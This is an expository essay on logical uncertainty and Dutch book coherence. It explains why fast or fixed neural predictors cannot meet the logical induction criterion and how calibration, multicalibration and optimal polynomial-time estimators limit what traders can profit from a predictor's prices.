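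Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal gives implications their own prices. He wanted to explain how a fact that scientists have known for years can support a new theory. Astronomers knew about the anomalous drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein produced his gravitational field equations. Einstein was already certain of the drift, so his new evidence for the equations was that they imply it. For a theory H and a fact E, Garber treats "H implies E" as a new basic statement, subject to the rule that H and "H implies E" can't both be true while E is false.

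Suppose E is certain, and a physicist gives these probabilities to the four remaining cases:

| | "H implies E" is true | "H implies E" is false |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| H is false | 0.10 | 0.40 |

H starts at 0.50. Once the physicist proves the implication, only the left-hand column remains, and H rises to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Pettigrew explains that this works only if the implication has its own price. Ruling out only the case where H is true and E is false would change nothing, because that case already had probability zero.

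Garber's scheme protects against traders who combine statements using "and", "or", "not" and his rule, but a trader who has proved an implication can still profit from its price. Under that rule alone, a predictor can even price "P implies Q" and "Q implies R" at 1 and "P implies R" at 0 without being incoherent. Garber's reasoner must also still be certain of every truth-functional tautology, so the student with Peirce's law still counts as incoherent.

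In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed making coherence relative to a limited set of sentences that the reasoner can work with. In the example of the large number N, a set containing only "N is prime" and "N divides 2^(N−1) − 1" doesn't include the link between them. If the set also contains the relevant instance of Fermat's little theorem, priced at 1, the predictor's prices of 0.30 for the first sentence and 0.20 for the second become incoherent. Whether prices count as coherent therefore depends on who chooses the set. Coherent prices are safe from traders who use only the sentences in the set, but a trader with one extra lemma may be able to make a Dutch book.

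### Keeping the theory and measuring the departure

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) return to their 2012 proposal, which leaves the classical standard unchanged. They start from Savage's challenge of representing uncertainty in a way that allows people to learn just by thinking or computing. One existing strategy is to relax the rules about which collections of statements need probabilities. Another comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined an assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", withholding some information from the statistician. A statistician who hears only that there is an unknown number from 0 to 9 can coherently give each value a probability of 0.10. But a statistician who knows that the number is a digit of pi would have to ignore relevant information to do this, which violates the principle of total evidence.

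They suggest accepting that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and using the rate of incoherence as a guide. A predictor with imperfect prices can then at least avoid making them worse. Take the original pi prices and the ten possible digits, and suppose the predictor has to add a price for "it is 5 or more". Any price from about 0.433 to 0.500 leaves the sure profit at 0.033, while a price outside that range raises it.

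This approach measures how much a trader could take from the predictor, but doesn't make the predictor safe from any particular trader. The measure is also a poor guide once the true digit is the only possible case, because the predictor would need to know the digit to calculate its own rate. For the statement "the digit is 7", the sensible price is 0.10. A predictor that tries to limit the rate without knowing the digit would instead choose 0.50 to minimise the worst possible rate, or 0 to minimise the expected rate, which is 0.10 at a price of 0 and 0.18 at a price of 0.10.

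### Learning by thinking

A standard for prices at one moment doesn't determine how they should change when a reasoner works something out. Pettigrew extends Hacking's account to cover this and distinguishes two ways of learning. A reasoner may learn that a statement it has already priced is true, as when the physicist proves "H implies E". It should then follow the usual rule of discarding the cases where the statement is false and rescaling the rest. A reasoner may also rule out cases directly, without having priced what it learned. For example, someone may realise that C means "A or B" without ever having priced the statement "C means 'A or B'".

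Pettigrew argues that Dutch book reasoning still constrains this second kind of learning, since a trader can bet both before and after it happens. The trader cannot guarantee a profit if the old prices come from a single probability distribution over the original cases, and the new prices come from that same distribution after the reasoner discards the excluded cases and rescales the remaining probabilities.

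This constraint can be very weak. Return to the predictor that has recognised no links between A, B and C, and so has eight possible cases. Both of these distributions reproduce its prices of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.50:

| Statements that are true | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A and C only | 0.10 | 0 |
| A and B only | 0 | 0.15 |
| A only | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B only | 0.25 | 0.10 |
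| C only | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| None | 0 | 0.05 |

The predictor then learns that C means "A or B" and that A and B can't both be true. Under the first distribution, the only remaining case with any probability is "A and C only", so the price of A rises from 0.35 to 1. Under the second, the only such case is "None", so the price of A falls to 0. The predictor has learned nothing about the digit itself, yet a trader can't make a sure profit from either change.

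Pettigrew also addresses when a reasoner should have thought harder, using Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Suppose correctly calling the digit "even" or "odd" wins 1. A guess is worth 0.50 on average. Computing the digit first guarantees the win but takes time and effort, so it makes sense only if that time and effort are worth less than 0.50. An ideal reasoner with unlimited resources gives up nothing by computing, and Pettigrew accepts logical omniscience as a requirement for such reasoners. Everyone else has to estimate the effort and value of a calculation before doing it, which also takes some thought.

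### Coherent prices that are still absurd

If a standard counts only the relations a predictor has recognised, its prices can pass more easily when it has recognised fewer of them. A predictor that hasn't recognised that C means "A or B" can price A at 0.90 and C at 0.10 and still pass. It can also price "N is prime" at 0.99 and "N divides 2^(N−1) − 1" at 0.01 until it recognises how the two are related.

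Sinan Dogramaci worries that such a standard is empty, since for any statement there could be somebody who hasn't yet ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that there may be no statement that everybody must be certain of, but each person must still be certain of whatever they have established. For example, he has taught logic many times and repeatedly proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so it would be irrational for him to give that a probability of 0.50.

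The reply shows that the standard has some content, but it doesn't help with statements the reasoner hasn't settled. Suppose a predictor hasn't ruled out any combination of even and odd digits among a million remote digits of pi. It can price "this digit is even" at 0.99 for each of them without allowing a Dutch book, although a trader who sells every share will make a large profit if half the digits are even.

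The same gap affects the judgements that mathematicians most want to make. Zhang's theorem on gaps between primes neither proved nor refuted the twin prime conjecture. If we consider only the relation between those two statements, a predictor that accepts the theorem is equally coherent whether it gives the conjecture a probability of 0.01 or 0.99.

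## Why a fast or fixed predictor fails the logical induction criterion

The logical induction criterion asks for prices, issued anew every day, that no trader whose program runs in time polynomial in the day number n can exploit. To exploit prices is to trade in a way that keeps possible losses within a fixed limit while possible gains grow without limit. A predictor that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proved that a computer can produce such prices, but its program is far too slow to use. A neural network trained on proved and refuted statements can quickly give a price for each statement. But it can't meet the logical induction criterion if its weights stay fixed, and continued training doesn't help if a trader can reproduce each day's prices in polynomial time.

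### Prices that never change

A network with fixed weights gives a theorem the same price every day. Garrabrant and colleagues introduce exploitation with such a case, in which a market (their name for a computable sequence of daily prices) has "1+1=2" at 0.50 every day and a trader buys one share a day. On some day t, the deductive process, a program that lists more and more proved statements, lists "1+1=2". The trader has spent at most 0.50t by then, and every share it buys from then on costs 0.50 and is worth 1, so its gain grows without limit while its possible loss stays bounded.

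The example doesn't mention networks, but it extends to a network with fixed weights, which is a market with constant prices. If the network's price for a theorem is p, the trader gains 1 − p a day. At a price of 0.999, the trader takes 1,000 days to gain 1, so a smaller error only slows the trader down.

Better training can't prevent this failure either. For any finished network, someone can write a version of the earlier program D that makes the network's price for "D prints 1" wrong by at least 0.5. Once the deductive process has settled that statement, a trader who bets on it every day makes at least 0.5 a day.

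### Overwriting what has been proved

The obvious fix is to put a lookup in front of the network. The lookup prices proved statements at 1 and refuted statements at 0, and the network prices everything else. A trader who buys "1+1=2" every day then earns nothing after day t.

A predictor can be right about every proved statement and still fail the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trivial reasoner that gives every statement probability 0 and changes it to 1 when a proof appears. In the limit, it gives probability 1 to exactly the provable statements. But a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute stays at 0 forever, so a trader can buy a share in it every day at a price of 0. The trader can't lose anything, and its possible gain grows without limit.

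A network that never outputs exactly 0 avoids that trade, but it may still price undecided statements inconsistently. In another of the paper's examples, the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. Suppose φ costs 0.20 and ψ costs 0.30. A trader who buys ten shares of each pays 5, and once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the twenty shares are worth at least 10 in every remaining case. The lookup corrects the price of "φ or ψ" but does not change the prices of φ and ψ, because neither has a proof. The trader can therefore repeat the purchase every day. To prevent this, the predictor would have to adjust all the undecided prices to fit the decided ones, which leads back to the coherence problem that Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved NP-complete.

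The lookup also acts only after a proof arrives. The paper describes a hypothetical program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and whose running time grows rapidly with the input. For each n, running the program on input n proves the statement "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", but the proof may come long after day n. If the network prices infinitely many of these statements below 0.90, a trader can buy a share in one, wait for the proof, gain at least 0.10 and then buy a share in another. A logical inductor's price for statement n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the program takes to run.

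A network might have learned that pattern, but a limit on input length guarantees that it will miss others. Suppose it assigns a default price of 0.50 to every statement too long for it to read. A trader can write ever longer true statements of the form "1+1+…+1 is even" and buy each one before the deductive process reaches it. If the default is 1, the trader sells false statements of the same form instead.

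### A trader with a copy of the predictor

A network that retrains every night does not have constant prices, but the next argument also covers many such networks. It follows from the paper's definitions but is not one of the theorems in the main text. It uses the program D to construct a trade that someone can repeat indefinitely.

For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "on day n, the predictor prices this sentence below 0.5". We can construct χₙ using Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard method for writing arithmetical sentences that refer to themselves. Running the predictor shows whether χₙ is true.

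The trader runs its own copy of the predictor to find the price of χₙ. If the price is below 0.5, χₙ is true and the trader buys one share. Otherwise χₙ is false and the trader sells one share. The trader then places no more bets until the deductive process has settled χₙ.

| Price of χₙ | Truth of χₙ | Trade | Gain once settled | Possible loss before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | true | buy | 0.80 | 0.20 |
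| 0.49 | true | buy | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | false | sell | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | false | sell | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Every bet gains at least 0.5, so after k settled bets the trader has made at least 0.5k. The trader must wait for each bet to settle before placing the next because the definition of exploitation counts every case that the deductive process hasn't yet ruled out, including cases in which the copy gave the wrong answer. A trader with a thousand open bets at prices near 0.5 could lose about 500, but with one open bet at a time the possible loss never exceeds 0.5.

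The trader also has to determine in polynomial time whether a bet has settled, but checking may be slow. The paper solves the same problem for a different trader. On day n, that trader runs the check for at most n steps and treats the bet as open if the check hasn't finished. This may keep a bet open longer than necessary, but every bet on a decidable sentence eventually closes.

The criterion considers only traders whose orders vary continuously with the market's prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying at 0.499 to selling at 0.500. This continuity rule doesn't prevent the trade either. The copying trader works out the answer beforehand, without using the quoted price, and submits an order to buy or sell one share. This order is continuous because it stays the same whatever the quoted price is.

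Adding the lookup to a fixed network makes no difference here. If the deductive process had proved χₙ by day n, the lookup would price it at 1, which would make χₙ false. If the process had refuted χₙ, the lookup would price it at 0, which would make χₙ true. A sound deductive process therefore can't prove or refute χₙ by day n, so the predictor still uses the network's price.

If the network retrains, the trader must also reproduce the training. It can do this if a single program can do all the work up to day n, including finding the proofs used as training data, in time polynomial in n. A deductive process that spends n steps searching for proofs on day n allows this. One that lists every theorem with a proof of up to n characters probably doesn't, in which case the argument fails.

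The trader's copy of the predictor must also be exact. If the predictor sets its prices using random numbers that the trader doesn't have access to, the trader can't compute which side of 0.5 the price will fall on. But such a predictor isn't a market under the paper's definition, which requires a computable sequence of prices.

A trader can win even without χₙ and other sentences about the predictor, which one could reasonably exclude as tricks, by doing more arithmetic than the predictor does. A program can compute the nth digit of pi in a number of steps polynomial in n, so a logical inductor's day-n price for "the nth digit of pi is even" must approach the sentence's truth value, since a trader who computed the digits could otherwise exploit it. A network with a fixed input length must eventually fall back on a default price, and if that default is 0.5, the trader gains 0.5 per share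 on every digit from then on.

### Why a logical inductor escapes

Sentences like χₙ also exist for logical inductors, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price for χₙ on day n approaches 0.5. Even when the price is close to 0.5, a trader on the correct side gains about 0.5. At a price of 0.5000 the sentence is false and a seller gains 0.5000, while at 0.4999 it is true and a buyer gains 0.5001.

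The inductor is protected because no polynomial-time trader can work out which side of 0.5 the price is on often enough to profit. The continuity rule makes traders who watch the quoted price insensitive to very small differences. Traders who try to run a copy of the inductor don't have time to finish. If they did, they could make the trade in the table and exploit the inductor, which the criterion rules out. So no logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations can produce its prices in polynomial time.

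The paper's algorithm is slow because it works out its prices in response to the traders. On day n, it combines the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders, then searches through possible sets of prices until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

A fast predictor can't meet the criterion by copying the inductor's answer. If it prices every χₙ at exactly 0.50, it satisfies the formula in the theorem, but every χₙ is then false, and a trader who keeps selling makes 0.50 each time. A logical inductor's prices instead lie on both sides of 0.5, and the fraction of true sentences returns close to one half infinitely often.

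### Why the criterion can't grade a model

The criterion applies to an infinite sequence of prices, but any test covers only the beginning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing every price on finitely many days never affects whether a market meets the criterion. In their example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after all its prices on day 23 are set to 0.

The reason is easiest to see when only finitely many prices change. Suppose a trader exploits the changed market. Another trader can store the changed prices in its program and use them to make the same trades in the original market. The two traders' profits differ only on trades at the changed prices, and by a finite amount, so if one profit grows without limit, the other does too.

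A tester who collects 10,000 prices from a language model therefore learns nothing about whether the model meets the criterion. Whatever the prices are, some logical inductor gives exactly the same ones and later corrects itself, and some exploitable market also gives them and then prices everything at 0.50 forever. The sure profit defined earlier doesn't have this problem, because a tester can compute it from a finite list of prices.

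The tester can't set a deadline for improvement either, because no computable rule can take any statement and any margin, such as 0.01, and name a day after which a logical inductor's price will stay within that margin of 1 if the statement is provable. If such a rule existed, a program could use it to decide whether any statement is provable by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof, which it eventually finds if there is one. The second checks smaller and smaller margins and later and later days for a price that is still too low after the deadline. It never finds one if the statement is provable, but it eventually does if the statement is unprovable, because the price then converges to something below 1. One of the searches would always succeed, but no program can decide provability for a theory that can describe computations.

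Deadlines for particular kinds of statement may still be possible, but the paper doesn't give any, and the general guarantees are weak. Combining two inequalities from the paper's proof gives a limit on what a trader can make from the algorithm. If the trader is kth on the list and never risks more than b, its profit from day k onwards is at most 3 × 2^(k+b). For the hundredth trader with a budget of 1, that is about 7.6 × 10³⁰. The actual profit may be far smaller, but the criterion would allow even this much, because it forbids only unlimited profit.

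### Which traders count, and what counts as a day

Limiting traders to polynomial time is partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues write that polynomial-time programs have useful mathematical properties, and that a stricter limit on traders would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. The copying argument also depends on this limit, because a trader can copy a predictor only if it has time to run it. Traders whose running time can grow only in proportion to n, for example, can't copy a predictor whose running time grows like n².

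Prices such as 0.50 for "even" on every digit of pi can therefore be safe from one class of traders but not another. In online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why the traders shouldn't be neural networks with a billion parameters. Another replied that every such network runs in polynomial time, but some functions don't fit into any network of that size. Testing against these networks is possible, but it sets a lower standard than the logical induction criterion.

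*Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, a forum post, shows that the class of traders that can exploit a predictor also depends on which days' prices are included. Suppose no polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor, and only its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on are kept, with the nth price coming from day 2^(2ⁿ). Then even exponential-time traders cannot exploit the shorter sequence.

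The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit the shorter sequence. A polynomial-time trader could then imitate it on the days kept in that sequence and do nothing on the others. The nth day kept is day 2^(2ⁿ) of the original sequence, and the imitator's time allowance grows with the original day number, so it soon has enough time to run the exponential-time trader. The imitator would therefore exploit the original inductor, which no polynomial-time trader can do.

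The converse can fail, because the prices on all the other days might fluctuate wildly and never settle. The stronger guarantee also takes a long time to arrive. If the inductor issued one set of prices per calendar day, the fifth set in the shorter sequence would appear after almost 12 million years. A language model has no built-in day number, so anyone applying the criterion to it would have to decide how much computing and how many new proofs make up one day. That decision would affect which traders the model has to withstand.

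### Whether ordinary machine learning might suffice

Some readers of the paper have asked online whether logical induction is necessary. Suppose a powerful training method searches efficient programs for the one that predicts mathematical truth most accurately without overfitting. If an efficient trader could still exploit that program's prices, the trader must be able to predict where they are wrong. Adding the trader's corrections to the program would make it more accurate, so a good enough search should already have found the improved version.

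The argument is sound for any one trader whose corrections the predictor can incorporate, and it explains why training might remove many practical ways of making money. But it wrongly assumes that a best efficient program exists. An improved predictor could run the old one and so price every old χₙ correctly, but it would have its own sentences of the same form, and a slightly slower trader could run a copy of it. Each repair therefore produces another efficient program that some efficient trader can beat.

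The objection is stronger if the search never stops and gets more computing power each day. One reader suggested that further learning could remove any remaining weaknesses. With enough growth, such a system would start to resemble the paper's algorithm, which also considers more programs every day, but it would no longer be a fast predictor.

The system would still use those programs differently. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that in standard ensemble methods, which combine the forecasts of many programs, each program has to make its own predictions. A trader can instead correct an inconsistency in the combined prices without predicting which statements are true.

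The paper also suggests a more practical hybrid, in which one chooses a limited area of mathematics and a collection of fast traders, then uses a method such as gradient descent to find prices at which those traders roughly stop trading. In 2016 the authors called its performance an open empirical question.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) shows that a market can reproduce the calculation performed by a simple neural network, with agents bidding for the right to carry out each layer. But this market learns by moving wealth between agents instead of by gradient descent, and the agents trade the intermediate results of a calculation instead of shares in mathematical statements. The construction therefore doesn't protect a network trained by gradient descent from traders who bet against its probabilities.

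## What minimising a loss guarantees against traders

Gradient descent lowers a predictor's average loss. A low average loss limits what a trader can make on average when the statements come from a fixed distribution, but it can't protect the predictor from a trader who looks for one weak spot after another.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives an everyday example of this kind of bet. A friend sees a car with number plate 7614829 and offers you 10 to 1 that the number is composite. At those odds, a share in "7614829 is prime" costs 1/11, or about 0.09. Roughly one in every ln N numbers near N is prime, so the probability here is about 0.06. Noticing that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 raises this to about 0.22, so the share is worth buying. This one loses, because 7614829 is 271 × 28,099, but someone who bought at that price for every such plate would make about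 0.13 a share on average.

### From a trader's profit to a better score

Let p be the price of a statement drawn from the distribution, and let y be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A trader looks at the statement and its price and chooses a stake c, from −1 (sell one share) to 1 (buy one share). The trader gains c(y − p), and the average profit g is the expected value of that gain:

g = E[c(y − p)]

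Any guarantee has to name a class of traders, such as those whose strategies a small neural network can compute.

A profitable strategy also shows how to improve the prices. Suppose the predictor moves each price from p to p + gc, which raises it where the trader buys and lowers it where the trader sells. The new Brier score is

E[(y − p − gc)²] = E[(y − p)²] − 2g E[c(y − p)] + g² E[c²]

The middle term equals −2g², because E[c(y − p)] is g. The last term is at most g², because c² is at most 1. The Brier score therefore falls by at least g². If a new price lands outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearer endpoint brings it closer to the truth. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) bases its main proof on this step, which comes from earlier work.

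For example, suppose half the far digits of pi are even, and a predictor prices "even" at 0.60 for all of them. It loses an average of g = 0.10 a share to a trader who always sells. Correcting every price to 0.50 lowers the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25, a drop of g² = 0.01.

So if no such correction can lower the Brier score by more than 0.01, no trader in the class can make more than 0.10 per statement on average. This guarantee is fairly loose because the limit on profit is the square root of the possible improvement in score. Limiting traders to 0.01 would require a predictor within 0.0001 of the best score that corrections can reach. The score can still be poor, as it is after this correction, even though traders who can't compute the digits can no longer profit.

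The same argument applies to Dutch books that recur across the distribution. If the predictor prices "even" at 0.60 and "odd" at 0.50 for every far digit, a trader who sells both makes 0.05 a share, and correcting the prices lowers the Brier score by 0.0025. Training therefore tends somewhat to remove systematic incoherence, but the incentive is small, and it almost disappears if the mistake affects only a few statements.

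### Traders who see only the price

A trader whose stake depends on the price alone can profit only from poor calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any loss that only the true frequency minimises, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its prices would lower its loss.

For predictors that are only roughly calibrated, they consider traders whose stakes change gradually. If two prices differ by 0.01, the stakes at those prices can differ by at most 0.01. The most that such a trader can make on average is the *smooth calibration error*. Let G be the largest fall in the Brier score from adding an equally gradual correction to the prices. Then:

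(smooth calibration error)² ≤ G ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

The left-hand inequality comes from the derivation above. The right-hand one gives the converse: if these traders can earn only a small profit, gradual corrections can improve the score only a little. A similar result holds for log loss if the corrections apply to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which a network usually computes just before its final probability. If such corrections can lower the log loss by at most 0.02, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.10.

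If traders must change their stakes gradually as the price changes, their profits can be small even when the predictor's errors are large. Suppose half the statements are true and half are false, and a predictor prices every true one at 0.55 and every false one at 0.45. A trader who could switch abruptly from selling at 0.45 to buying at 0.55 would make 0.45 on every share. A gradual trader's stakes at the two prices can differ by only 0.10, so the average profit is at most 0.0225. The continuity rule in logical induction restrains traders for a related reason, but it sets no fixed limit on how fast their orders can change.

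Minimising a proper loss doesn't always produce calibrated prices, even when the predictor can output them. Błasiok and colleagues show this for logistic regression, a simple model whose price follows an S-shaped curve. In their example, each case has one feature x. Half the cases are false, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are true, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. Cases with x below −1 are certainly false, those above 1 are certainly true, and those in between are equally likely to be either. The best S-shaped curve slopes through the middle region, where the true frequency is flat, so its prices are wrong there. Logistic regression could price every case at 0.50, which would be calibrated, but the sloped curve has a lower loss. A step-shaped correction would lower the loss further, but logistic regression can't represent one.

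A deep network can represent such a correction by adding a few layers. The same paper suggests that this is why many large networks are well calibrated without special treatment, since further training or an extra layer should already have found any simple correction that would noticeably reduce the loss. The authors prove this for an idealised kind of training that minimises the Brier score plus λ times a measure of the network's complexity. If every gradual correction stays within the allowed family of networks and adds at most 1 to the complexity, the trained network's smooth calibration error is at most √λ. They give only informal arguments for ordinary gradient descent.

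The relevant loss is also the loss on new statements, which can be much higher than the loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues use this gap to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly, was poorly calibrated.

### Traders who also read the statement

A calibrated predictor may still lose to a trader who bets based on features of the statements. *Multicalibration* limits the average profit of every trader in a chosen class whose stakes can depend on both the statement and its price. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 as a fairness standard that required predictions about people to be calibrated within many overlapping groups. In mathematics, a group might contain all statements about primes, or all numbers that pass a certain divisibility test.

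Whole numbers near 7.6 million, like the one on the number plate, show the difference. About 6.3% of them are prime, rising to 23.7% among those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. (Kosoy's 0.22 comes from rounding earlier in the calculation.) The table gives the most that each trader can make per number against three predictors:

| Price of "N is prime" | Brier score | Trader who sees only the price | Trader who also tries dividing by 2, 3 and 5 | Trader who also tries 7 |
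|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 for every number | 0.059 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.097 |
| 0.237 if 2, 3 and 5 all fail to divide N, otherwise 0 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 1 or 0, after a full test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three predictors are calibrated, and each extra divisibility test that a trader can run rules out another kind of ignorance.

In their paper on multicalibration, Błasiok and colleagues prove that minimising the Brier score over large networks usually protects against traders that are smaller networks. Suppose the predictor has n nodes and the trader has k. A network with n + k + 2 nodes can compute both and use the trader's bets to correct the prediction. So if the trader makes a large profit, either the predictor was far from the best score for its size, or adding k + 2 nodes improves the best possible score by a lot. Such large improvements can't happen at many sizes, because the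 best score starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0.

For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, if an n-node network scores within ε of the best score for its size, no k-node trader can make an average profit above √(α + ε) against it. For traders with 1,000 nodes, and with α and ε both set to 0.005, the limit is 0.10 and there are at most 200,400 exceptional sizes, or about 2% of the sizes up to ten million. Adding a small penalty for each node to the training objective removes the exceptions. The result holds however complicated the truth is, even if the predictor's own score is far from perfect.

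Exceptional sizes do occur, at least for simpler predictors that read a fixed set of inputs, so a better proof could not eliminate them entirely. The paper's example is a majority vote, which carries over to digits of pi. Suppose a predictor judging the statement "more than half of these 101 digits are even" can read only the first 100 digits of each block. If the digits behave like fair coin tosses, a trader who reads only the last digit, buying if it is even and selling if it is odd, makes about 0.04 per statement, however the predictor uses the other 100 digits.

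The theorem assumes unlimited data and computing power, and a network whose score is close to the best possible for its size. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds such a network, and the authors warn against concluding that training automatically produces multicalibration.

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) generate short texts about paper submissions, leaks of confidential data and company debts from rules they wrote, so they know the exact probability of each outcome. If a model's log loss exceeds that of the exact probabilities by K, a trader who picks any group of cases and any range of prices, and always buys or always sells within them, makes at most √(K/2) per case on average. When they estimated multicalibration error from samples, it was positive even for the exact probabilities, because it is the largest of many noisy averages and so is partly luck. A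 tester who searches through many traders should therefore try the most successful one on fresh statements.

The benchmark doesn't test the theorem about network sizes, and its method is hard to transfer to mathematics. A mathematical statement has an exact probability of 0 or 1, so K would be the model's whole log loss, including the part that only enormous computations could remove.

### Telling real answers from simulated ones

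Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace the trader with a tester who tries to tell true answers from simulated ones. The tester receives a statement with either its true answer or one simulated by tossing a coin weighted by the predictor's price, and accepts or rejects that answer. A predictor passes if every tester in a chosen class accepts true and simulated answers almost equally often.

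Each tester corresponds to a trader. For a given statement, a tester who would accept "true" but reject "false" is like a buyer, one who would do the opposite is like a seller, and one who would treat both answers alike doesn't trade. The difference between the two acceptance rates equals the size of that trader's average profit or loss.

This definition suits mathematics because it allows the answers to be determined in advance. If half the statements in a set are true but no efficient program can guess which ones better than chance, a price of 0.50 for each statement passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues point out that such a model can be wrong about the world in ways no efficient observer can detect.

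They define four levels of test:

| What the tester can see | Size of predictor that is enough |
|---|---|
| The statement and answer | Proportional to s/ε² |
| The price as well | Proportional to s/ε² |
| Prices of other statements, on request | s × q^O(1/ε²) |
| The predictor's code | Doubly exponential in a power of 1/ε |

The testers are logic circuits of size s, ε is the allowed difference in acceptance rates, and q is the number of extra prices a tester can request. In the last row, the testers' size may grow with the predictor's code. Passing at the second level is essentially multicalibration. Passing at the first level is multiaccuracy, a weaker condition in which the trader's stake can't depend on the price.

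In mathematics, the jump at the third level can be understood through reductions between questions. Suppose a hard question reduces to several easier ones, and those to easier ones still. A tester can check the predictor's answer to the hard question by requesting prices for the easier ones and combining them, without solving the hard question itself. Dwork and colleagues use a chain of such reductions to show that passing quick tests can require a much slower predictor. Their proof assumes that counting cliques (sets of points in a network that are all linked to one another) is about as hard as it appears.

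Predictors that pass the fourth level exist. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a trader with a copy of the predictor can always win, because the order of events differs. Dwork and colleagues fix the statements and their answers first and then construct a predictor for them, whereas the copying trader starts with a finished predictor and writes the sentence χₙ about its price.

### Estimators that no fast program can beat

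Kosoy applies the idea to computational questions, such as whether a given number is prime. Each size k has its own distribution of questions. An *optimal polynomial-time estimator* is a fast program whose Brier score no other fast program can beat by more than an amount that shrinks as k grows. A second definition requires every fast trader's average profit against the estimator to shrink as k grows. Kosoy shows that the two definitions are nearly equivalent under some technical conditions. A small limit on profits gives an equally small limit on improvements in the Brier score, but a limit of ε on improvements gives a limit of about √ε on profits, as in the derivation above.

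These estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are calibrated, and adding the estimates for two mutually exclusive events gives an optimal estimate for the event that either occurs.

One existence proof resembles ordinary training. It applies when a fast program can generate random questions along with their answers, or unbiased estimates of those answers. The estimator generates a sample, runs every program up to a certain length on it for a limited time, and uses the one with the lowest squared error to answer the new question. It finds that program by brute-force search, whereas a neural network would use gradient descent.

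An optimal estimator doesn't always exist. Suppose there is only one question for each size. At each size, either the program that always outputs 0 or the program that always outputs 1 is exactly right. An estimator that does nearly as well as both must therefore be almost perfect, which is impossible if the questions are hard. A logical inductor can keep its prices near 0.50 on a sequence like this, as it does with χₙ, because a trader has to work out in advance which answer is right each day.

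Kosoy also doubts that it makes sense to give probabilities to claims such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", since nobody knows how long a bet on such a claim would take to settle. Logical induction, by contrast, gives every sentence a probability.

The criteria differ in what the trader can use and what they limit:

| Criterion | What the trader can use | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The price | Average profit on a fixed distribution |
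| Multicalibration | The price and the statement | The same |
| Outcome indistinguishability | At higher levels, other prices or the code | The same |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimator | The question and any fast program | Average profit as the questions get larger |
| Logical induction | All prices so far and any polynomial-time program | Total profit over an infinite sequence of days |

A limit on a trader's average profit and the logical induction criterion do not imply each other. A limit of 0.10 on average profit permits a trader to make 0.05 on each of an endless supply of statements, and so to accumulate any amount. A logical inductor can have any prices for its first million days, so a trader might make nearly 1 a share in any test that ends before then.

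### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee depends on how far the predictor's score is from the best score that corrections could reach, which nobody knows in advance. Training may stop early, and gradient descent can miss patterns that a short program would find. A tester can train a small network to act as the trader, correct the prices using the network's stakes, and check whether the Brier score falls on fresh statements. If the score falls, the tester has found both a profitable trader and a better predictor. Otherwise, a different trader might still succeed.

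The guarantee also averages over all statements, including those the trader doesn't bet on. Suppose a trader bets one share on a fraction s of the statements and makes h on each. Moving those prices by h in the trader's favour lowers the overall Brier score by sh². If corrections can lower the score by at most 0.01, a trader who bets on a quarter of the statements can make up to 0.20 a share, one who bets on 4% can make up to 0.50, and one who bets on 1% can make up to 1.00, the most any share can yield. A trader who can choose which statements to ask about could ask only about the ones they profit from. Mathematicians who consult a predictor also choose their questions, and they are likely to ask about the few conjectures they are working on.

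Moving to a new distribution weakens the guarantee too. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, argues that a machine can learn true probabilities from data that aren't independent, but not if the data lack a stable distribution. But Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator remains optimal, with a larger margin of error, if statements become more or less common only by bounded factors that a fast program can compute. By the same reasoning, if no statement is more than five times as common in the new distribution as in the old one, a limit of 0.10 on average profit becomes a limit of 0.50, provided the original class of traders includes those who scale their stakes by the change in frequency.

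That result doesn't cover a predictor trained on decided statements and then used on open ones. Training labels come from proofs and calculations, so open conjectures never appear in the training distribution, and no finite factor bounds the ratio between the two distributions. Whether a statement has been decided also depends on how hard it is to prove or refute, and a fast program generally can't determine that from the statement alone.

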